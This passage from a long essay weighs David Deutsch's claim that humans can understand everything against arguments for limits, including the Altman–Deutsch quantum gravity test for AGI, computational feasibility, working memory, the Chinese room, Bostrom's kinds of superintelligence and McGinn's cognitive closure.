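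Deutsch has a third answer. He would draw the line below almost everyone, at the level of serious brain defects, so no ordinary IQ score marks the boundary. This commits him to the very strong claim that, given enough time and memory, the people at the bottom of Patel's survey differ from Einstein only in their software.

His conclusion about humanity could hold without that claim. If only some people were universal explainers, there would still be nothing beyond all humans. But if healthy human brains differed in the kinds of things they could ever understand, the ability to explain would not be all or nothing even within our own species, and it would be much harder to believe that the best human brains happen to be as good as any brain could be.

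### The quantum gravity test

On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared on stage at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer. According to TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, his host, Mathias Döpfner, asked Altman about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch by live video from Oxford.

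Deutsch does not think good answers alone show general intelligence. In remarks reported in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he said we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". He said human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, and science is about seeing a problem, guessing at explanations and testing them. When a system turns prompts into output, somebody else chooses the problem.

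Altman then proposed a test, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. Suppose that in a few years a model called GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum physics. Suppose it could also tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it was thinking about and why it decided to work on them. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

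He could agree even though he had argued in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that an AGI has no fixed, testable criterion of success, and that testing during its creation could do harm. In the same essay, he shared Turing's expectation that we will know an AGI when we see one. Altman's test is closer to that kind of recognition than to an exam, because nobody could write down the right answer in advance.

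Windows Central objected that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at many other things. On Deutsch's view, one real act of explanation would be enough to show general intelligence, because the ability to explain is general wherever it exists. Someone who thinks this ability comes in degrees would want to see the model work on other subjects as well.

A paper that appeared in November 2026 can be compared with the test. *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist associated with Stanford who also works at OpenAI, claimed major progress towards uniting general relativity and quantum mechanics. He worked intensively with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and used about 400 million tokens, the small pieces of text that such models process. One of his calculations, for a process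 involving two hypothetical particles of gravity, gave a finite answer where the traditional approximation gave infinity.

In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim (2026) judged that the paper does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. The paper starts from general relativity and converts the theory's variables into quantum ones. Multiplying quantum variables in a different order can lead to a different theory, and the result may not reproduce general relativity at large scales. Oppenheim found that the paper solved none of the big problems that stalled this approach in the 1980s. Rzeczpospolita also quotes the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri, who was more favourable and said that the paper contains work that would once have taken years.

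Even a much better theory might take years to test. General relativity predicted that starlight would bend as it passed the Sun, but astronomers couldn't check this until the eclipse of 1919. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that physicists already have several mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity, including string theory, but lack experiments to choose between them. An AI could produce another consistent theory that doesn't describe our universe.

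AI is even further from meeting the part of the test about choosing the problem, though it is now very good at problems that people set. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) describes a collection of unpublished theoretical physics problems that would each take a leading researcher about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them, but physicists had chosen the problems and already knew the answers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, among that month's AI results, but also says that human researchers set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

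If a model did pass, that would be strong evidence that a program can create explanations, as Deutsch has always said. The judges would need to check its story against records of the work, because a language model could invent a convincing account of its motives afterwards.

If the model passed, we would learn very little about human limits. The judges would have to follow the model's explanation, so they would understand the theory even though a machine found it first. Deutsch would expect that, and Rees could accept it too, since he thinks only that some truths are beyond us, and this theory would not be one of them.

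Suppose a machine had a correct theory that no human could ever follow. Its story would make no sense to the judges. Even if every prediction they tested came true, they could not say that the machine had explained anything to them, because Deutsch insists that prediction is not explanation. The machine would never pass the test, even though it understood something that we could not.

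## When limits of speed and memory become limits of understanding

Deutsch's argument about hardware applies to minds with enough time and memory. Real minds have limited amounts of both, and a shortage of either can prevent them from ever solving some problems. It is less clear whether a shortage can also limit what they understand, because computing an answer is not the same as understanding it.

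### No physical machine is fully universal

A Turing machine's tape never runs out, but laptops and brains have finite memories, which limits what they can compute. Suppose a machine with ten internal states and no tape reads a row of brackets and must check whether they balance, so that (()) passes and (() fails. As it reads ten opening brackets, it passes through eleven states, counting the one it starts in, so at least one state must occur twice. Say it is in the same state after three brackets as after eight. If three closing brackets follow in each case, it will give the same answer, though only the row with three opening brackets balances.

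A machine with a trillion states has the same problem with a longer row, so strictly speaking, no machine with a fixed memory is universal.

Even if people could make more memory whenever they needed it, and so had something close to an endless tape, they would still need time to fill and read it. In *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, Šekrst and Skansi (2021) imagine a person working alone in a large factory, who could make a lot of things in ten years but couldn't even visit every workstation in an hour. A computation can also reuse memory but not time, just as a clerk can erase a page and write on it again but can't get back the hour spent filling it.

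Someone who lives for 80 years and does one step of a calculation every second, without sleeping, could complete about 2.5 billion steps. They could never finish a calculation that needs more. A computer doing a billion steps a second could complete about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ in the same time, but some computable problems need far more.

### Computable and feasible

A problem is computable if some algorithm would eventually solve it, and feasible if an algorithm can solve it with an amount of time and memory we could really have. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to computability and too little to feasibility. Whether a program takes 10 seconds or 20 may matter only to engineers. But he thinks some gaps are so large that we have to treat them as differences in kind, such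 as the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

Computer scientists study how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. Trying every string of n binary digits takes 2ⁿ steps, so one extra digit doubles the work. The first kind of growth is called polynomial and the second exponential. Computer scientists usually call polynomial methods efficient and exponential ones inefficient. This distinction usually matches what computers can do, but Aaronson admits that it is only a rough guide, since a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps.

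Gödel raised a problem of this kind in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. A computer can find out whether a statement has a proof of a given length by trying every string of that length. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 binary digits, and Aaronson says the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer can check them all. Gödel asked whether there was a much faster method. Computer scientists now ask more generally whether we can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions we can efficiently check, a question known as P versus NP. According to Aaronson, nearly all experts assume we can't.

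He describes the gap between polynomial and exponential growth as larger than a small difference, such as n steps against 2n, but smaller than the difference between finite and infinite. The hardware speed analogy leaves out gaps of this size. A new laptop has a small lead over an old one, and no computer has an infinite lead over another. But one mind could have a finite lead over another that the slower mind could never make up in the time it has.

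### The travelling salesman

A salesman has to find the shortest route that visits 20 cities, including his own, once each and returns home. He can visit the other 19 in 19! orders (19 × 18 × 17 and so on down to 1). Each route is the same length in reverse, so there are 19!/2 different routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. The obvious method is to measure every route and keep the shortest.

A clerk who measured one tour a second would need about 1.9 billion years, while a computer that measured a billion a second would need about 1.9 years. As in the hardware speed analogy, both follow the same procedure and would get the same answer, but only the computer will finish. Speed therefore affects which answers can be reached in practice, even though it doesn't change which are computable.

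Extra speed soon stops helping much. Adding a twenty-first city multiplies the number of tours by 20, and adding a twenty-second multiplies it by 21, so the work takes 420 times as long. With a third extra city, it would take 9,240 times as long. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore handle only about two more cities in the same time.

A better method helps more. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, proposed what is now called the Held–Karp algorithm. Suppose the salesman starts at A, visits B, C and D in some order, and then goes to E. He can do this in six ways, all of which leave him at E with the same 15 cities still to visit. Whatever route he takes from there, the shortest of the six is the best way to begin, so he can forget the other five. The algorithm applies this idea to every group of cities, starting with the smallest groups and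 using those results for the larger ones. For 20 cities it takes roughly 4 × 10⁸ steps, which would take the clerk about 13 years at one step a second.

| Cities | Computer measuring a billion tours a second | Clerk doing one Held–Karp step a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 years | 13 years |
| 21 | 39 years | 29 years |
| 22 | 810 years | 64 years |
| 25 | 9.8 million years | 660 years |

The fast computer finishes first with 20 cities. With 21 or more, the clerk finishes first despite being a billion times slower, which shows that a better idea can matter more than speed.

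For 20 cities, the algorithm has to store about five million partial routes, so the clerk would need about 100,000 pages at 50 routes to a page. A clerk who made one mistake in every thousand steps would make about 400,000 in total. Doing every step seven times and taking the majority answer would probably remove them all, if the mistakes were independent, but the work would then take 93 years instead of 13. Error correction makes long calculations possible, as Deutsch says, but it takes time.

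Aaronson gives an example in which people had the better idea. By the pigeonhole principle, if you put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes, some hole must contain more than one. When he wrote, standard programs for solving logical puzzles tried one arrangement after another, and needed an exponential number of steps to find that none gave every pigeon its own hole. Humans are much slower than those programs, but they see at once that there are too many pigeons, which the programs missed.

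This example and the Held–Karp algorithm both suggest that a superior mind's most important advantage might be better ideas. But an idea that is hard to find can be easy to explain. A reader can follow the Held–Karp algorithm in a few minutes without being able to invent it.

### How much a person can hold in mind

Some ideas might be too big to pass on to another person. Working memory is the most obvious obstacle, because it limits how much a person can consider at once. The psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind, such as the digits 9 1 7 0 3 1 2. Nelson Cowan later put the limit at about four chunks, which are meaningful groups of items. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, a paper on these limits, gives the example 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but only four chunks for someone who recognises the groups.

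The exact number depends on the material and the test. The same paper reports that people could recall about eight digits or six concrete words in some experiments, and could hold four or five colours but only one or two shaded cubes in others. According to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, when Chen and Cowan stopped people from silently rehearsing a list, those people recalled about three chunks, however long the list was and whether each chunk was one word or a familiar pair. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a debate about what causes the limit. Some psychologists think there are about four slots, while others think any number of items can share a limited resource, with each item becoming less precise as more are added.

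The links between items may matter more for understanding than the items themselves. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) reports two experiments in which people remembered lists of words and were then tested on one word from each list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but they mostly chose another word from the same list and very rarely one that had not been there. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which belonged where. Oberauer concludes that working memory limits how many temporary links people can maintain. Explanations consist largely of links, so this limit could make a complicated explanation hard to follow even if every part of it is familiar.

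Chunking makes up for much of the limit on working memory. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) points out that chunks can contain other chunks, as paragraphs contain phrases, which contain words, which contain letters. If every chunk stood for four smaller ones, six levels would cover 4,096 parts. Mathematicians do something similar with sums of two squares. Once they know what a norm is, they can think of it as one thing instead of keeping track of a², b² and the rest.

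### Can we understand everything piece by piece?

Chunking works when you can use a group without thinking about what is inside it. A pendulum clock may have hundreds of parts, but someone who knows that the weight drives the gears and the pendulum controls their speed can ignore the individual teeth.

At the other extreme is a box with 1,000 switches and a lamp, where each setting of the switches turns the lamp on or off with no pattern. A complete description would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, one for every setting. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy uses cases like this to argue that an advanced AI could not explain all its decisions. He says a useful explanation has to be simpler than the whole system but keep everything relevant, which makes it a kind of lossless compression. But no method can losslessly shorten every string of n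 binary digits, because there are 2ⁿ of them and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one.

The counting is correct, but a better mind wouldn't understand a patternless box any more than we do. With enough memory, it could store every entry and predict the lamp perfectly, but it couldn't say why one setting works and another doesn't, because there is no reason. Šekrst and Skansi make a related point about a child multiplying 771 by 81. She knows 7 × 8 by heart and uses a procedure for the rest. If she had memorised the product of every pair of two- and three-digit numbers, she could answer without calculating.

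Some explanations may have a pattern but still contain thousands of interacting parts in their shortest form. A mind with a huge working memory could consider all the parts together, but a human could not and might try to understand them piece by piece.

With 1,000 parts there are 499,500 pairs. Someone who spent a minute on each pair, eight hours a day, would finish in just under three years. With good notes, they could then work out what would happen if a particular part changed. That is more than memorising, and it includes some of the abilities that make up understanding. But they might have to work out each new case from the beginning, without seeing why some changes matter and others don't, like the reader who checks every line of a long computer proof and can't say why the theorem is true.

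During those three years, they might also notice that 50 of the parts always act together, and start treating them as one. If they found enough groups like that, they could compress the explanation enough to understand the whole. People often can't know in advance whether this will happen, since no general method can find the shortest description of everything. So Deutsch can always hope that better concepts will make a complicated theory manageable, but such concepts may not exist for every theory, and even the best ones may not fit into four chunks.

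### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment about the difference between carrying out steps and understanding them. As Degrees of Clarity's *Computational Complexity in the Chinese Room* describes it, you are in a sealed room and receive messages in Chinese, which look to you like meaningless squiggles. You use a rule book in your own language to work out which squiggles to send back. If the rules are good enough, people outside will think a Chinese speaker is answering them. You follow every rule correctly but understand none of the conversation. Searle concluded that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese just by running a program either.

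Many people reply that the person in the room is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Both sides agree that the person doesn't understand it, so we don't have to decide whether the system does.

Now suppose the rule book contains the program of a superior mind. With enough time and paper, you could carry out every step of its thinking and write down its explanation of something no human has understood. But the explanation might mean no more to you than the Chinese did.

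In practice, you would not live long enough to copy even one second of a person's thought. Aaronson puts the number of synapses, or connections between neurons, in a human brain at about 10¹⁴. If one second of thought took only one step for each synapse, copying it at one step a second would take you about three million years.

Some of Searle's critics think he makes the program seem too simple. Readers can easily picture the rule book as a giant table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation, and looking up replies in a table hardly seems like understanding. Aaronson shows that such a table would be finite if conversations had a maximum length, but far too large to fit in the observable universe. A program small enough to exist would probably need to represent concepts, learn and reason, and the critics say these abilities would give us much better grounds for thinking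 that it understood. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position on it.

The size of the rule book also affects what the person in the room can learn. They could learn nothing general from a table with an unrelated entry for every case. But they could study a compact program and might eventually work out what some of its parts represent. They would then be starting to understand the superior mind's ideas, though by investigating the rules rather than following them.

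### Are people and superintelligences different classes of machine?

Yampolskiy compares the gap between people and a superintelligence to the gaps between classes of machine in the theory of computation. A machine with a fixed number of states can't check whether brackets match in sequences of every length. A machine that also has an unlimited stack of memory can, but it can't do everything a Turing machine can. He argues that people will similarly fail to understand some of a superintelligence's explanations. A machine that could hold a trillion items in short-term memory, compared with about seven for a person, would seem to us to have infinite capacity.

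But he concedes that the machine's memory would be finite, and that people and superintelligences are theoretically in the same class "given infinite time". The comparison with classes of machine therefore fails if we take it literally. A machine with ten states and one with a trillion both fail on a long enough row of brackets, because each has a fixed number of states. The larger machine can still check a great many rows that the smaller one can't, so his argument does support a very large practical gap. A person can close that gap by counting the brackets on paper, but paper helps less when understanding depends on seeing many links together.

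He also claims that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. In his example, a bank's AI decides on loans by weighing 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is inaccurate, and one that lists all 100 with their weights is not much use.

This difficulty is real for some decisions, but it doesn't apply to explanations in general. The proof with Gaussian integers is completely accurate, applies to infinitely many numbers and takes a few lines. In another of Yampolskiy's own examples, a chess program explains why it gave up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. A decent player might be able to follow that explanation by moving the pieces on a board.

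### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes three ways a mind could be far better than ours. One is to do what a human mind does, but much faster, which he calls speed superintelligence. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes his example of an emulation, a copy of a brain that runs on a computer. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

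A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together and is best at problems that divide into separate parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, so it can do things that humans can't in practice.

Speed, numbers and cleverness can each help with the travelling salesman problem. A computer can measure tours quickly, a million clerks can divide the tours between them, and someone cleverer can think of the Held–Karp algorithm. More clerks would help less with an explanation that has to be understood as a whole, because each of them might understand only a part.

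Speed can sometimes substitute for quality, as when a fast computer solves the problem for 20 cities without a clever method. But doubling a machine's speed halves the time for every task, whereas a better idea can make one task millions of times shorter and leave another unchanged. Someone also has to think of that idea. With an extremely fast calculating machine, Diophantus could have tested his pattern on trillions of numbers, but the results would not have shown him that he should look for Gaussian integers.

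Bostrom distinguishes what a mind can do itself from what it can eventually do with the help of minds it creates. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, the three kinds of superintelligence have different "direct reach" because they are good at different tasks, but the same "indirect reach" because each could eventually produce the others. For instance, a speed superintelligence that does a thousand years of work in a day could use that time to design a mind of higher quality.

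This supports part of Deutsch's point. If people can build any one of the three kinds of superintelligence, they have the same indirect reach as all of them, and humanity could eventually get done any task that a superintelligence could do. But indirect reach doesn't require understanding. A physicist's parents produced someone who understands quantum theory, but they may not understand any of it themselves. Deutsch claims that people can understand everything, which would require direct reach.

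### Is it only equipment?

Some people think that all of a superintelligence's advantages would come from its hardware. The same reading-group summary says that computer components can be ten million times faster than neurons, and that a machine can have many more of them because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull. On this view, a superintelligence would surpass people the way a crane does, by doing more of something they can already do. In one version of the view, there is a fixed number of ways any mind can deal with limited resources and conflicting information, and people already have them all.

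Nobody has shown that such a list is complete. Its defenders can't imagine another way of thinking, but that is weak evidence that none exists, for the same reason as in DragonGod's case.

Even if they are right, equipment can matter for understanding, because working memory is equipment and it affects which explanations a person can follow. Someone without a crane can carry a thousand bricks to the top of a tower one at a time, but can't carry up a single ten-tonne beam. If every explanation breaks into pieces that fit into human working memory, better equipment only saves time. Otherwise, people without it will never understand some explanations.

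### Adding the hardware to ourselves

Deutsch would reply that people could add the same equipment to their own brains. Suppose a woman has an operation that increases her working memory from four chunks to forty. She now understands a theory that no one could follow with a smaller working memory. Is this human understanding, and could she explain the theory to her brother, who hasn't had the operation?

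There are good reasons to call understanding gained with an implant human. We already give people credit for what they understand with the help of writing and computers. Aaronson asks why a test of human abilities should allow pencil and paper but not a computer, and he mentions Andrew Drucker's research on using a collection of stock photographs to extend the memory available for mental arithmetic. It is hard to find a point between a notebook and an implant where the understanding stops being the person's own. If someone with an implant keeps her memories and interests and can explain a theory in her own way, she has learned something new, as a child does when she grows up and learns algebra.

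It would be different if the implant contained an entire alien mind that understood the theory and told her its conclusions. She would then be like the person in the Chinese room, or like someone with a very clever friend.

The reply could also rule out too many limits. If a limit doesn't count whenever surgery could remove it, then by Deutsch's own account chimpanzees have no limit either, and people aren't special. He can answer that the chimpanzee would need a new program, while the woman needs only more memory. But nobody knows whether a mind that has always worked with about four chunks at a time could use forty without changing how it thinks, and a big enough change would amount to a new program.

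Her brother's position is clearer. She could give him the theory's predictions to test or a proof to check line by line. She could also simplify the theory, as adults do in Yampolskiy's example when they tell a five-year-old that a baby comes from a seed and an egg and leave out DNA. He might learn every part of the theory and still not see how the parts work together. If the theory can't fit into fewer than forty chunks, no explanation will let him see that, but the operation would.

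## Cognitive closure: the argument that the human mind has fixed limits

The brother can't follow his sister's theory because it has more parts than his working memory can hold. A mind might also have plenty of memory but be unable to form the concepts a theory uses. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn calls this cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property or understand that theory.

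Different minds are closed to different things. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, such as the properties of electrons. A thing is no less real because a particular mind is closed to it. Electrons are as real as bananas, although a monkey can think about bananas and not about electrons.

McGinn imagines a mind that works the way the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought ours do, so that all its ideas are copies of things it has sensed. Such a mind could never form the idea of an atom, so it could watch ice melt but never find out why. The physical world would always seem mysterious to it, but only because of its own limits. McGinn thinks we are in the same position with consciousness.

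### Why McGinn thinks we cannot explain consciousness

The mind–body problem is to explain how brain activity can produce experiences such as the pain of a stubbed toe. McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains this. To someone who understood P, he says, the link between brain and consciousness would be no more remarkable than the link between the liver and bile. So McGinn believes in a limit on human understanding without believing in anything supernatural. Deutsch overlooks this position when he objects to such limits.

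McGinn considers how we might discover P and argues that every method fails:

1. Introspection, or attending to our own experience, acquaints us with pain but not with how pain depends on the brain.
2. Perception shows us the brain's shape, colour and texture. These are features of things in space, and McGinn thinks that no spatial feature could explain an experience. He challenges readers to imagine seeing anything in a brain that would remove the mystery.
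3. Inference takes scientists beyond what they can see, but McGinn thinks it leads only to more things of the same general kind. For example, they arrived at the idea of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of visible objects. Physical events in the brain have physical explanations, so scientists who study those events would never need to introduce P.

The third step is the weakest, because researchers don't have to study the brain on its own. They can ask a patient what she feels while they record her brain activity, which gives them physical facts and conscious experiences to explain together. McGinn can't object that we learn about the two through different faculties, since he argues in the same paper that we can see intelligible connections between concepts from different faculties. He may be right that no human theory will connect the brain to consciousness, but he doesn't show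 it by ruling out each method separately.

McGinn gave a more general reason in a 1993 book. As *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) explains, he proposed that people understand things by finding basic elements and the laws under which they combine. In geometry, lines and planes combine to make solids, and in language, words combine under the rules of grammar. Similarly, once we know that water molecules can slide past each other, we can see why water is a liquid. But no arrangement of neurons seems to explain pain in this way. If we can only understand things as combinations of elements, and consciousness isn't such a combination, we will never understand it.

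Vlerick rejects the claim about how people understand things, pointing out that economics, climate science and epidemiology rely on statistics and don't seem to fit the pattern. McGinn could reply that statistics often show that something happens without showing why. Researchers can establish that smoking causes cancer by comparing large numbers of people, but to understand how, they have to study what smoke does to cells.

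A bigger problem with McGinn's claim about consciousness is that he has to know a good deal about its nature to know that it isn't a combination of elements governed by laws. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) point out in *The end of science?* that his own theory doesn't allow him to know this much. Consciousness may only seem to be something else because people have not yet found the right elements.

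People have had this sense of mystery for a long time. *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* (Arias Domínguez, 2019) recounts that the physicist John Tyndall told a scientific meeting in 1868 that the passage from the physics of the brain to consciousness is unthinkable, and that we lack the intellectual organ to make it. McGinn calls the long record of failure suggestive but not conclusive. Arias Domínguez also mentions that when Max Planck, who later helped found quantum mechanics, started university in 1875, his physics professor advised him to choose another subject because physics had nothing left to discover.

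### Other reasons to expect fixed limits

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for cognitive closure from the mind's structure, without relying on consciousness or evolution. As Vlerick reports it, any theory of the mind has to give the mind some built-in structure, because things without one, such as bricks, don't have beliefs. Fodor found it hard to see how a structure could avoid limiting what a mind can believe, so he concluded that there are thoughts we are not equipped to think. He also held that all our basic concepts, even "proton", are innate, and that we have no guarantee that they include the ones a true science needs.

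But a built-in structure doesn't always exclude something useful. A universal computer has a small set of fixed rules, and those rules allow it to run every program. Vlerick adds that a mind unable to represent a thing in one way may be able to represent it in another. Suppose one creature locates a point by two coordinates, while a second divides space into frames, divides the frame containing the point into smaller frames, and so on. The second creature may be unable to think in coordinates, but it can locate the point as precisely as the first.

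This works for points if both creatures only need to get close. But if the second creature always divides a frame into tenths, it can't pick out the exact point a third of the way along a line, because the sequence 0.3, 0.33, 0.333 and so on never reaches it. Two ways of representing the world may therefore cover the same things or different things. Vlerick claims only, and correctly, that limits on how we can think don't prove that any part of the world is beyond us.

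Chomsky argues that a mind's limits come from the same source as its abilities. Children learn a language from limited evidence because, in his view, they are born prepared for languages of a certain kind. That preparation also prevents them from learning other kinds of language in the same way. Chomsky thinks people also have a "science-forming faculty", which limits the theories we can reach. He calls the questions we could answer "problems" and the ones we never could "mysteries". How parents pass traits to their children was a problem even before the discovery of the structure of DNA, because people were capable of finding the answer.

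Any learner needs some preferences. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 will probably guess that 8 comes next, but infinitely many rules fit those three numbers, and a mind with no preference among them would have no reason to choose one guess over another. But preferring some guesses doesn't make a mind unable to reach others. If the next number turns out to be 10, the same person can drop the first guess and eventually notice that 2, 4, 6 and 10 are each one less than a prime number. Likewise, a linguist with a notebook might slowly work out the grammar of a language that no child could pick up. Chomsky's argument gives us reason to expect that some truths will be very hard for us and easier for a different mind, but showing that we could never reach them takes a further argument.

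The psychologist Steven Pinker bases his case on natural selection, which tends to solve immediate problems using few resources. Our ancestors needed to find food and get along with each other, but they didn't need to understand the whole universe. Pinker therefore asks why we should expect the mind to understand everything.

This is a good reason not to assume that we can understand everything, but it doesn't show that there is anything we can't. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens notice that people have only dealt with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum physics. They would have been wrong, even though human brains have changed little since then. Other philosophers use evolution to argue the opposite. Nicholas Rescher held that a world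 in which intelligent creatures evolve must be intelligible. But our ancestors could have survived by understanding only the parts of the world they had to deal with.

Rees is impressed by how far brains that evolved on the African savanna have got in understanding quantum physics and the cosmos. But in his Prospect essay he suggests that any universe complicated enough to produce us may therefore be too complicated for us to understand. This doesn't follow, because simple laws can have complicated results. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, and people understand them completely even though nobody could study every possible game.

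In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn calls cognitive closure a biological law but says the suggestions about what causes it are not very impressive.

### Does the comparison with animals work?

McGinn, Chomsky and Rees all draw on the limits of other animals, such as the chimpanzee that will never understand quantum theory. Their comparison can be put as an argument:

1. The minds of other animals evolved, and there are things they can never understand.
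2. Human minds evolved too.
3. So there are probably things that humans can never understand.

This is an argument from analogy, so its conclusion could be false even if its premises are true. In *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, Demircioglu (2016) compares it to an argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. Reid noticed that other planets, like Earth, have sunlight and moons, and inferred that they might also have life. Such an argument can show that a possibility is worth taking seriously, provided that the similarities are relevant. For example, the fact that a book's cover is the same colour as a good book's is no reason to think it is worth reading.

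The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel think language makes humans different from other animals in a way that matters to this argument. A dog can neither explain electrons nor ask about them, whereas people can ask how brains produce consciousness. We can form and understand an unlimited number of sentences from a finite stock of words and some rules for combining them. Dennett refers to the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. One of its books must be the best statement of the solution to the problem of free will that fits in under 500 pages of short, grammatical English sentences. Dennett asks why we couldn't understand the solution if we can understand every sentence in the book.

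Kriegel holds that anyone who understands a question must also understand its possible answers. If so, McGinn can't be right that we understand the question about consciousness but could never understand its answer.

Kriegel's principle is plausible for yes-or-no questions. Someone who understands "Is it raining?" knows what each answer would mean. But people asked why the tides rise long before anyone had the concept of gravity. They understood the question, but they couldn't understand the answer without that concept. The dispute is about whether people can always acquire the concepts they need, and being able to ask a question doesn't settle that.

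Dennett's library doesn't settle the question either. A language can have endlessly many sentences and still be unable to express some things. A composer can write endlessly many tunes in musical notation, but none of them will state that it is raining. English is much more flexible because its speakers can add words, but they have to explain each new word through concepts the reader already has or something the reader can experience. The best short English book on free will might still be a poor one, because a good explanation might need concepts that English speakers could never acquire. Even if the book were correct, a reader might understand each sentence without seeing how the sentences fit together.

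Demircioglu replies to Dennett and Kriegel by distinguishing two kinds of closure. An animal may be closed to something because it lacks the language to ask about it, but some closure has nothing to do with language. For example, a monkey presumably can't know what it is like for a bat to find its way by echoes. Teaching the monkey English wouldn't help, since English speakers don't know either. Demircioglu points out that people who agree with Thomas Nagel's argument that we can never know this still think we understand the question.

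*On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences* sets out McGinn's own argument about the bat. To understand a theory fully, you have to grasp every concept in it. A theory of how a bat's brain produces its experiences would contain the concept of those experiences. You can grasp that concept only if you know what the experiences are like, which requires having them. We can't have them, so we can't fully understand the theory.

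The argument is about bats, so it doesn't show that we could never explain our own consciousness. It also depends on how much of a concept we need. Vlerick describes a colour-blind man who learns which things are red by asking his wife. He could also learn how light of different wavelengths affects the cells in her eyes, and explain why she confuses two colours in dim light. He would understand a good deal about colour vision without knowing what red looks like, and we could be in the same position with bats.

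Language therefore weakens the comparison with animals but doesn't refute it. People can notice gaps in their understanding, ask about them and invent new words, and no animal we know of can do the same. These abilities still don't give us access to everything, as the kind of closure Demircioglu describes shows. But not knowing what an experience is like is different from being unable to understand why something happens, and Rees and Deutsch are concerned with the second limit.

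Even if Kriegel is right that we could answer every question we can ask, there might be questions we could never ask. Demircioglu notes that Kriegel doesn't rule this out, and Kriegel himself writes that we can't presume that an evolved mind is immune to every kind of ignorance in principle. Demircioglu's further reply, *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017), also rejects Kriegel's direct argument against McGinn.

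He does not accept McGinn's own case, however. In *An Analysis on McGinn's Mysterianism*, Işıkgil (2017) reports that Demircioglu thinks McGinn's claim that there is a natural solution contradicts his reasons for saying that we can't find it. Işıkgil disagrees. The comparison with animals can support the possibility of human limits even if McGinn is wrong about where they are.

### Having a theory and finding it intuitive

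Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two abilities. Representational access is the ability to build an accurate theory of some part of the world. Imaginative understanding is an intuitive grasp of a theory one already has. McGinn concludes that we will never have the true theory of consciousness, but much of his evidence is that thinking about consciousness bewilders us. This is evidence about our intuitions, and people have often found true theories bewildering.

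The two abilities can occur together or separately:

| | We find the theory intuitive | We don't find it intuitive |
|---|---|---|
| We can reach the true theory | The heart pumps blood around the body | Quantum mechanics |
| We can't reach the true theory | We accept a false theory that makes sense to us | Consciousness, if McGinn is right |

Astronomers once believed Ptolemy's theory that the Sun and planets go round the Earth. They understood the theory, but it was false. So we can't tell whether a theory is true by whether it makes sense or seems absurd to us.

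Boudry and colleagues use the tesseract, a four-dimensional version of the cube, to show how people can reason beyond what they can picture. A square has 4 corners and 4 edges, and sliding it at right angles to itself sweeps out a cube. The cube has 8 corners, 4 from the square's first position and 4 from its last. It has 12 edges, 4 from each of those positions and 4 traced by the moving corners.

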